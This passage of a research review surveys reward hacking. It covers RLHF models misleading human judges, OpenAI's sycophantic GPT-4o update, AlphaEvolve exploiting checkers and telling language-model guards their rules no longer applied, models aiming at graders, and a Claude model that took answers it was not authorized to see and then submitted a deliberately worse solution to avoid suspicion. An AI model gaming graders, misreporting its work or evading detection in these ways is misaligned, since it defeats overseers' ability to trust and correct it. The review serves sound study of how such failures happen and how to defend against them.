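Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this second gap. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. For the question task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on preferences from the public site Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. They then paid 35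 readers to judge the answers, with 3 minutes for each, and 10 programming students to judge the programs, with 10 minutes for each.

The false positive rate below is how often people accepted a wrong output, counting only tasks the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | People's error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
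| Questions, judged arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the second reward model, people judging the trained model's answers did worse than chance. Their effort didn't drop. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

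Before training, the models often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence when arguing for a wrong answer, which made the mistake easy to spot. Afterwards, their arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. Their wrong programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test suite but all of the evaluator's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the suite but failed the evaluator's first test.

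The programming result depends partly on how the researchers set the reward. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because they had noticed that people wrote only two or three simple tests each. This made the trained model likely to fool people who test that way. The reward did match people's verdicts about as well as two people agreed with each other, so it was a fair substitute for their judgement. The question-answering results don't have this problem because they used real preference data.

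When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, not reinforcement learning itself. People with more time or expertise might have been harder to fool, but the study didn't test that.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

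The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this, combined with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so optimizing for them can make a policy more agreeable. In an earlier statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may give a thumbs-up to an answer that calls a rash decision brave, then regret the decision a month later.

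The update's effects are hard to attribute to a single cause because it also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

OpenAI's pre-release checks failed. It gave the new model to a small number of users and measured their ratings, preferences and usage, and they seemed to like it. But this test was a poor reference score because it relied on much the same kind of approval that the update rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both the test and the update's reward. The company's other automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded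 well. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let testers' concerns block a launch even when the numbers look good.

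## When is the checker exploited instead of the specification?

The thumbs-up ratings behind ChatGPT's flattering update were a poor guide to what users needed, but nothing suggests that OpenAI's software miscounted them. A different kind of failure occurs when a checker passes outputs that don't meet the specification as written.

The checker is exploited when it passes an output that a perfect checker applying the same specification would reject. If a specification requires only ascending order, a sorting function that returns an empty list exploits the specification, because even a perfect checker would pass it. A function that returns [3, 1, 2] exploits the checker if it passes because it crashed a testing program that counts crashes as successes.

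Every false accept is caused by either the specification or the checker, so the false-accept rate q is the sum of the rates from each. If the specification causes false accepts on 0.7% of outputs and the checker on another 0.3%, perfecting the checker still leaves q at 0.7%. This distinction doesn't apply to a learned reward model, because only its scores specify what it rewards.

### One optimizer, many checkers

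*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* applies AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding agent, to 67 mathematical problems with a variety of checkers. In most cases, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a mathematical object, such as an arrangement of points. The checker gave each program a fixed amount of time and scored the best object the program found. The paper describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited faults in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions.

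Some faults arose because the checker tested a condition at only some of the points where it had to hold. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the checker tests it at 0, 0.5 and 1. The function (x − 0.1)(x − 0.4) passes, with values of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.54, but it is negative everywhere between 0.1 and 0.4. Few functions chosen for other reasons would be negative only between the tested points, but if being negative there raises the score, an optimizer will tend to find the ones that are.

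A finer grid only shrinks the gaps between tested points, but a limit on how fast the function can change makes it possible to rule out negative values inside them. If the tested points are h apart and the function changes by at most L per unit, every point is within h/2 of a tested one, so a value of at least Lh/2 at every tested point guarantees that the function is never negative. The example has a slope of at most 1.5, so it would need a value of at least 0.375 at each of the three points, and it fails this test.

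The first problem the mathematicians tried had a related fault. They wanted a function f that makes the smallest value of

∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, for t between 0 and 1,

as large as possible compared with the square of the area under |f|. The best possible ratio is known to be at most 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the checker estimated the integrals numerically. In the end it always found a highly irregular function that fooled the estimate and earned an impossibly high score.

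If they tried again, the mathematicians would allow only step functions with a fixed step width, which worked well on similar problems. For these functions, the integral changes linearly with t between consecutive multiples of the step width. Its smallest value is therefore at one of those multiples or at an end of the range, and a computer can find it by adding up products, without estimating any integrals. This would remove the exploit because the optimizer could no longer submit the functions that the checker handles badly.

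The mathematicians built other checkers to be cautious from the start. In a problem about points in the plane, they gave the worst possible score to any arrangement with two points almost touching or three almost in a line, because rounding errors could lead to wrong results in such cases. In another problem, the goal was to find the largest object, or "sofa", that fits through a three-dimensional corridor with two turns. Standard geometry software accumulated errors and often failed after thousands of steps, so they wrote a checker that counts only the small cells that provably stay inside the corridor throughout. By this count, AlphaEvolve's sofa has a volume of at least 1.81. Their best estimate is 1.84, and the two earlier candidates had estimated volumes of 1.74 and 1.77. Leaving out the doubtful cells lowered the measured volume only slightly and prevented the optimizer from gaining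 from them.

A tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad exposed a gap in the specification instead. The task is to place rectangular tiles on an n × n grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. The prompt asked for a method that works for every n, but the score used only perfect squares. For those, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, or 45 tiles when n is 36. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares, but the one the mathematicians tested on other sizes gave inconsistent results. The checker counted the tiles correctly but never scored other sizes, and AlphaEvolve selected programs by their score, not by whether they did what the prompt asked.

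Some surprising scores are valid results rather than exploits. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results contradicted what the mathematicians believed was the complete answer. The mathematicians then found that they had overlooked a consequence of one of their conditions. Another mathematician later proved the inequalities that the results had suggested.

### Language models inside the checker

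The mathematicians also let AlphaEvolve write programs that send questions to cheap language models. In one game, a program had to identify a hidden function and could send simple questions to a model that had been given the function. The model was instructed never to reveal it, but the evolved programs used questions that made it do so. After that, the best programs differed mainly in how quickly they extracted the function. Allowing only "yes" and "no" as replies stopped this, although many of the replies were wrong.

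In one logic puzzle, three guards stand in front of three doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind door A. A program may ask two yes/no questions before it opens a door. Its score is its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors, with cheap language models playing the guards. Opening a door at random earns $70 on average.

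AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards follow their rules. It averaged only $83 because the models playing the guards made mistakes on its convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The evolved programs then manipulated the models, eventually with messages that the guards' rules no longer applied, and the average reached the maximum of $110.

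The checker in this example first failed by scoring a correct answer too low. If the guards had been reliable, the logical strategy would have earned $110, the most any program could earn. Because they were unreliable, a manipulative strategy scored higher. The winning program is also worse at the puzzle as written, since a guard who always lied would answer its direct question with a lie. In *EvilGenie*, OpenAI's Codex similarly hardcoded answers far more often on problems whose tests rejected valid solutions.

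### Exact arithmetic

Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits. In this floating-point format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶, and then subtracting 10¹⁶ leaves 0 instead of 1. Such rounding errors are harmless in most calculations, but an optimizer searching for numbers that satisfy an inequality may settle on some that satisfy it only because of rounding.

Rational arithmetic avoids this by storing each number as a fraction of two whole numbers, which a computer can add and multiply exactly. It is slower, partly because the whole numbers grow. The sum 1/7 + 1/11 + 1/13, for example, already has a denominator of 1,001. For one problem, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* compares a fast floating-point checker known to be leaky with a slower, more reliable rational one. A related sphere-packing problem required rational arithmetic and extra precision.

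A developer can also use both, with a fast checker to guide the search and an exact one to judge the result. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, did this to find an upper bound on ω, a number that describes how quickly the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size. Later work in 2026 superseded their bound, but their method of certifying it is useful wherever a result depends on an inequality. An earlier theorem guarantees that ω is at most Ω if

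E + M · Ω ≥ 8 log₂ 7,

where E and M are formulas involving nearly 7 million adjustable parameters. The search for good parameters used floating-point numbers.

A separate program then rounded the parameters to fractions and recalculated everything exactly. Most logarithms aren't fractions, so the program replaced each one with a nearby fraction that made the inequality harder to satisfy. For example, log₂ 7 is 2.80735…, so a checker could use 2.8074 on the right-hand side, which raises the requirement from 22.4588 to 22.4592. On the left, it would round down values that help satisfy the inequality and round up values that count against it. If the inequality still holds after this rounding, it must also hold for the true values.

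One term needed more care because it is itself a maximum, the highest entropy of any distribution that meets certain conditions, and underestimating it would make a solution look better than it is. Dupont and colleagues therefore required a certificate, consisting mainly of a candidate distribution y and a number ε measuring how far y is from satisfying the equations that hold at the maximum. They proved that the true maximum is at most H(y) + 2ε, where H is the entropy, and the checker uses this upper limit. A poor candidate has a large ε, which only weakens the final bound, so an error in this term can't make a solution look better than it is.

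The exact check doesn't guide the search, so if the floating-point score is very easy to exploit, the whole search could still be wasted on solutions that fail the exact check at the end. Exact arithmetic also wouldn't reveal a mistake in the verification code.

### Protecting a proof checker

Proof languages have legitimate ways to leave a proof unfinished. Lean has a placeholder for a missing proof, and Dafny and Verus (a verification tool for Rust) let a programmer tell the checker to assume a statement is true. People use these features while working and remove them later, but an optimizer could leave them in. A program that assumes a contradiction can "prove" anything.

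Bursuc and colleagues tested language models on their benchmark of formal specifications by having each model fill in marked gaps in a file. Their software inserted the model's text into the original file. To be accepted, an answer had to pass a script that looked for known ways to disable the proof checker or weaken the specification, and then pass the proof checker, which ran on the assembled file. The researchers also anticipated that a model could hide the specification by writing text in two separate gaps on either side of it, but no model tried this.

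These safeguards aren't equally strong. Searching for suspicious patterns catches only the tricks that somebody has thought of. Taking the specification from the original file is safer, because a model can't alter text that it doesn't supply. Proof checkers can also reject unfinished proofs themselves. The screening script sent its warnings back to the model, which could then try again. With a limit of five attempts on most tasks, this probably did little harm, but over thousands of training steps a model could learn which tricks the script misses.

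A specification can also contain its own answer, as when the model in Tan's thesis returned the helper function that defined the area of a farm. In Dafny and Verus, the author can mark such a function as "ghost", meaning proofs may refer to it but the running program may not call it. Bursuc and colleagues used this as a partial remedy, but a model can still copy the formula, and they expect models to take some hints from any specification.

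They then read five randomly chosen successes for each language and task source, at most 125 programs. They found no cheating that the screen had missed, but about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. With these safeguards in place, nearly all the remaining problems came from the specifications.

### A judge overwhelmed during training

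Proof checkers apply fixed rules, but many checkers use a language model for at least part of the decision. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. Whenever an agent's action changes something, the checker compares that action with a list of correct actions. It requires exact matches for details such as which email the agent replied to, and it uses a language model to judge whether free text, such as the body of a message, is equivalent to the reference text.

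When the researchers used an early version of this checker as a training reward, an agent learned to exploit it on search tasks. These tasks ask for a piece of information, so the agent's final message is the only action to check. The agent began to fill its messages with increasingly complex text that resembled computer code. The judge accepted one of these messages even though it contained no meaningful information. In the rubric experiments described earlier, by contrast, judges mostly gave answers too much credit for related or partial content.

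The exact checks had little effect on these tasks because almost all the reward depended on the judge's assessment of one message. Froger and colleagues added a general check on message style, which stopped this exploit and prevented further reward hacking in their follow-up experiments.

They also compared their checker with human verdicts on 450 runs. Of the runs the checker accepted, 99% were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by a judge that received all the actions and criteria at once. These runs came from various models attempting the benchmark, and apparently not from agents trained against the checker, so the 99% shows that the checker works well on ordinary attempts but not how it would fare if agents were trained against it. They also tested the checker on correct runs that they had altered in known ways, and they note that such tests catch only the faults that somebody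 anticipates.

### Models that aim at the grader

AlphaEvolve's programs exploited faults that the search came across. A language model can also reason about how its work will be scored and aim for the score directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that pursues the task itself whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

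The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, which implied that graders prefer one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If R₁ is how often the first copy uses the style its grader prefers, and R₂ is how often the second copy uses that same style, the measure is

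ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)].

A positive value means that the model favors the grader's preferences over the user's. The model needs beliefs about both, because a model that knows only what graders prefer might adopt that style on the assumption that users want the same. Stating the preferences in the prompt wouldn't work well, because a capable model may recognize the test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want to see.

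To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a different party (graders, users or OpenAI's leadership), and the method identified the right target each time on short Python tasks. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, though more on some than on others. Preferences between the other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

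In one task, the model had to choose between finishing its work and keeping a promise to a supervisor. The documents described the grader as favouring one choice and OpenAI's leadership as favouring the other.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

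On the measure above, the gap grew from 0.7 to 4.2. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the larger change came when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. It then usually kept its promise, even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task.

Training on reward hacking had a similar effect. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some feature of the documents made one party more persuasive. Their results cover only the tasks they tested, and the o3 versions weren't the released product. Still, this is the adversarial kind of Goodhart effect that Gao and colleagues thought in 2022 their models were too weak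 to show.

A developer who checked only the model's written reasoning would miss some of this behaviour. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30–32% of runs and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Anthropic used a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

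### Can hidden tests stay hidden?

Held-out tests work as a reference score only if the optimizer can't learn what they contain. Højmark and colleagues report that when METR, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, some versions of o3 also searched for the grading program and read it in up to a third of runs.

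Hiding the test files is therefore not enough if the agent's code runs alongside them and can report back. It is safer to run the submitted program without access to the expected answers, then compare its outputs with them on another machine. Scores can also leak information, as the coin-flip example showed, so developers should limit or withhold intermediate scores. Some coding benchmarks lack even basic isolation, because they accept test results from an environment the agent can write to.

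A model can get a believable score even when the isolation has failed. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Comparing visible and hidden scores might not have exposed this. A record of the files the model opened would be better evidence.

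Well-isolated hidden tests remain useful even against a model that optimizes only for its grade. If the model can't find out what the tests check, its best strategy is to meet every requirement they might cover. But a model can pass whether it aims to do the task or only to satisfy the grader, so passing doesn't show what it will do when it believes nobody is grading its work.

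## Which checker errors do the most damage in controlled comparisons?

Studies of exploited checkers have used different tasks, models and training methods, so it is hard to tell which faults matter most. In a controlled comparison, researchers train the same model in the same way against several checkers, then measure the results with a better checker. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that the error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the errors.

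### Random errors

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how training responds to such errors. Let T be the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Training favours answers that earn more than others to the same problem. A correct answer earns T on average and a wrong one earns F, so the direction of learning depends on

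J = T − F.

Correct answers become more common if J is positive, and wrong answers come to dominate if it is negative. A checker that accepts 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones has J = 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so it still pushes the model toward correct answers. In the basic theory, a smaller positive J slows learning but doesn't change the final accuracy.

Real training usually stops before that point. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, models trained with J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false accepts. A model trained without added errors scored 20.8.

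Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts. Reversing 20% of the groups reduced performance by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% reduced it by about two, though the loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points, given the uncertainty. A reversed group pushes the model in the opposite direction from the correct one. If a fraction p of groups is reversed, the average push is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times the correct push, which is 60% when p = 0.2.

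Errors on single attempts did more harm than reversing whole groups, because they change which attempts in a group look best. At a rate of 10%, single-attempt errors lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while group reversals lowered it only to 0.891.

Tolerance of checker errors also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with 40% of rewards flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. One Qwen model improved by 21.4 points on the same benchmark when its rewards were random, perhaps because it had seen the problems before. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so their results may make faulty checkers look safer than they are.

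### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model attempted a problem, so the model could not learn to cause them. A systematic error, by contrast, depends on something in the problem or the answer, such as a particular word. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimals, using checkers that were perfect except for one deliberate fault. The table gives the share of new problems that the trained models solved per attempt.

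| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
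| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The last two faults differ only in which word the checker rewards. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put it at the start of an answer and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. They stopped improving because almost every answer already earned full marks. Models rewarded for "python" began to write code and invent its output instead of doing the arithmetic.

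Egashira and colleagues tested this explanation with dozens of three-word phrases. When a phrase was common at the start and usually appeared in worse answers, rewarding it led to collapse. For instance, a model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating the prompt instead of solving the problem. Rewarding common phrases that appeared in better answers caused a plateau. Rare phrases linked to worse answers disappeared and did no harm.

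A checker with a lower error rate before training could still do more damage. One that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer did worse than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers, probably because it taught the model to aim too high or too low. When the "python" fault worked only half the time, the models didn't exploit it and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. A plausible reason is that honest answers soon succeeded more than half the time and so earned more reward.

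Models can often learn to avoid systematic false rejections. When a checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

The faults were artificial and the task was simple, but the main pattern held in repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter model. The pattern also depended on what the model tended to write. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the fault involving that word didn't affect it.

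Some systematic errors depend on the problem, and the model can't trigger them at will. The weak tests that Zhang studied accepted ordinary mistakes and barely affected accuracy on new problems. Wrong answer keys can do more harm. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers replaced correct answers in the key with the model's own wrong ones. The loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% of the key wrong to 9.8 points with all of it wrong. Papers reach different conclusions about whether noisy rewards are harmless or destructive partly because they often study different kinds of error.

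### Measuring a checker before training

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can score the reasons for a decision exactly. An access-control policy allows or blocks an AI agent's request based on ten features, such as the user's role and whether the data include credentials. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can check them all.

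The model sees the policy, the request and the decision, and writes a short explanation. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and minimal if no feature can be dropped. Precision P is the share of cited features that belong to a minimal set. Recall R is the share of a minimal set that the explanation cites, using whichever set gives the highest share. The explanation's true quality is

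2PR / (P + R),

minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

Suppose a policy blocks requests only when the user isn't logged in and the data include credentials. Three explanations of a blocked request cite different features, and three faulty checkers score them. The sufficiency checker measures how often the decision stays the same when the cited features are fixed and the others vary. The outcome-only checker tests only whether the explanation states the right decision. The harsh checker halves the true score.

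| Features cited | True quality | Sufficiency | Outcome only | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two that matter | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One of the two | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| All ten | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| **Selection error** | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Average error** | 0 | +0.17 | +0.33 | −0.33 |

Selection error is the chance that a checker scores the worse of two outputs higher, with a tie counting as half. The sufficiency check ranks one pair correctly, ties another, and wrongly scores the explanation that cites everything above the one that cites a single relevant feature, so its selection error is (0 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5. Average error is the mean of the checker's score minus the true quality, which is positive for an optimistic checker and negative for a pessimistic one. The harsh check gets every score badly wrong but always ranks the explanations correctly,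 and ranking matters most when training compares answers within a group.

### One model trained against seven kinds of faulty checker

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact checker and seven kinds of faulty checker. True quality started at 0.731 on 96 test cases from policies the model hadn't trained on. Where the table gives two results, they come from separate runs.

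| Checker used in training | Selection error | Average error | Final true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Can't distinguish some related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Random noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Random noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
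| Random noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |

Training with the exact checker raised true quality to an average of 0.871. In the first run with the sufficiency check, the checker's score on the test cases was 0.940, but true quality fell to 0.667 because the model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, only three of which mattered. It scored 1.00, but its true quality was 0.55. The explanations became slightly shorter during training, so a developer who watched only for long answers would have missed the padding.

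The outcome-only check failed in another way. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight in a group usually earned full marks. Because their scores didn't differ, 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal.

Random noise changed whether the checker counted each feature as cited. With ten features, a noise rate of 15% per feature affects about 80% of explanations. The noise weakened learning, and at rates of 15% or more the model ended up worse than it started.

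The language-model judge did no measurable harm in its single run. Its selection error was low, and it only had to identify the features that an explanation cited, while ordinary code calculated the rest of the score. Identifying cited features is much easier than applying a whole rubric, where weak judges have caused models to learn the wrong behavior.

### Is optimism worse than noise?

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula to these results:

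damage ≈ β · s · u,

where damage is the loss of true quality compared with the exact checker, s is the selection error, and u is the share of training steps that gave any signal. The slope β was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so optimistic errors appeared to do 2.3 times as much damage.

That ratio depends heavily on u. The recall-only check and 15% noise had almost the same selection error, but the noise did slightly more total damage. Half of the recall-only check's steps gave no signal, so it did its damage in fewer updates and its slope is steeper. The checks differed more clearly in the scores a developer would see. The optimistic checks gave nearly perfect scores, while the noisy ones gave scores below the true quality.

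A second implementation better supports the claim that optimism is worse. In ten further runs with the sufficiency check, the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, and with the recall-only check it was 0.122. The damage from noise at the three rates was 0.024, 0.018 and 0.071. The ratio of slopes was 3.2, but its 95% interval was 1.0 to 10.5.

The size of the damage did not replicate. In the original runs, the sufficiency check had caused an average drop of 0.218. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, including numerical precision and longer training, but none accounted for it. Training settings can matter a great deal, though. Under an earlier recipe that didn't limit the size of updates, the model trained with 15% noise collapsed to 0.083. One run with the exact checker also fell to 0.401 under that recipe, so noise did not cause all of the collapse.

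All of these results come from one narrow task and models of about 4 billion parameters. The measured selection error also depends on which outputs the researchers compare. They used six kinds of explanation, including one that cites every feature, so their audit was bound to expose a checker that rewards padding, but it could have missed an exploit that none of the six used. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which proposes fuzzing checkers before training, similarly warns that finding no false accepts among the generated cases doesn't rule them out elsewhere.

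### Rules and models as mathematics checkers

Developers face this choice when they train models on mathematics. A rule-based checker uses handwritten rules to compare the final answer with a stored one, so it may not recognize that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same. A language model used as the checker can recognize such equivalents but may also accept nonsense.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) found that more than 99% of the answers accepted by three popular rule-based checkers were correct. But the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest dataset. They rejected more correct answers when stronger models wrote them, because those models solved complex problems that the checkers handled badly.

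Rule-based checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more. A model would have difficulty exploiting this fault on problems whose right answers are smaller, because it can't change what the right answer is.

Huang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a hybrid checker, which used a small language model to recheck only the answers that the rules rejected. Average accuracy on six benchmarks reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% using rules alone. To improve the hybrid, they trained its language model to judge answers. Among answers the rules had rejected, it then recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

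This more accurate checker was worse for training. After about 450 iterations, the reward jumped while the reference score, given by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The model being trained had learned to submit a single opening bracket or a long string of gibberish. The rules couldn't prevent this, because the hybrid passed every answer they rejected to the language model to be checked again. The trained model's best accuracy was 55.6%, barely higher than with rules alone.

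xVerify, a checker that gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, held up much better than the checker that the model had exploited. During training, xVerify's reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference. In separate attacks, misleading opening phrases fooled it 0.2% of the time, compared with 35% for the exploited checker. A version with only 0.5 billion parameters was about as resistant, so size doesn't explain the difference. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives an attacker more text to influence.

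Many of these attacks also worked on the language model in the first hybrid, even though the model being trained never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model being trained, which had 7 billion parameters, was too weak to find the exploits. A successful training run is therefore limited evidence that a checker will withstand a stronger optimizer.

### What training records can't reveal

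Researchers noticed these exploits because they had a better checker for comparison. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer can't reliably detect false accepts from the training record alone, because the rewards, and therefore the record, are identical whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. The shared errors in Afrin and Shihab's panels of evaluators are hard to detect for much the same reason.

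Moya and colleagues also derived when exploits make up a growing share of accepted answers. Let h be that share, and let G, H and N stand for correct answers, exploits and rejected answers. For each group, s is the direction in which changing the model's parameters most increases the logarithm of the group's probability. The share grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h · |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

If each group had a separate parameter, the first term would be −1 and the squared length would be 2, so exploits' share of accepted answers would grow only if it already exceeded half. In a neural network, the groups share parameters, so learning to give correct answers can also make exploits more likely. In one simulation, exploits' share grew from only 30%.

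The researchers then trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to replace digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits of each answer, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to new problems, but only 2.2% were correct.

Next, they audited some of the accepted answers during training and used the results to make the known exploits less likely. They removed the part of this correction that would have changed how fast the overall acceptance rate was rising, so the training shifted probability from exploits to correct answers. Auditing every accepted answer raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%. The audits were always right, and the task had one obvious exploit that a small sample would reveal. Catching rarer or more varied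 exploits would probably take many more audits.

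## Can revising or combining specifications keep them ahead of the optimizer?

Moya and colleagues used audits during training to make known exploits less likely. A developer can also use each exploit to repair the specification, which gives the optimizer a new target. How well this works depends heavily on who or what finds possible failures and confirms them.

### Learning from counterexamples

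Program synthesis, the automatic search for programs that meet a specification, offers the clearest case. As Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia (2021) explain in *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles*, counterexample-guided synthesis alternates between proposing a program and checking it:

1. A synthesizer proposes a program that works on every input stored so far.
2. A checker looks for an input on which the program violates the formal specification.
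3. If the checker finds one, it adds that input to the stored ones, and the loop returns to step 1.
4. If the checker proves that there is no such input, the search is over.

Suppose the program should return the larger of two numbers, x and y. The formal specification requires the result to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them.

| Round | Proposed program | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
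| 1 | Return x | Fails when x = 0 and y = 1 |
| 2 | Return y | Fails when x = 1 and y = 0 |
| 3 | Return x if x ≥ y, otherwise return y | Proved correct for all inputs |

In round 3 the synthesizer could have proposed x + y, which also works on both stored inputs. The checker would then have found another failure, such as x = 1 and y = 1, where the sum is 2.

In this loop, the list of examples grows while the specification stays the same. A program that fits only the examples can't end the search, because the checker covers every input. Reusing a fixed test set is less safe because its scores measure performance on only a sample.

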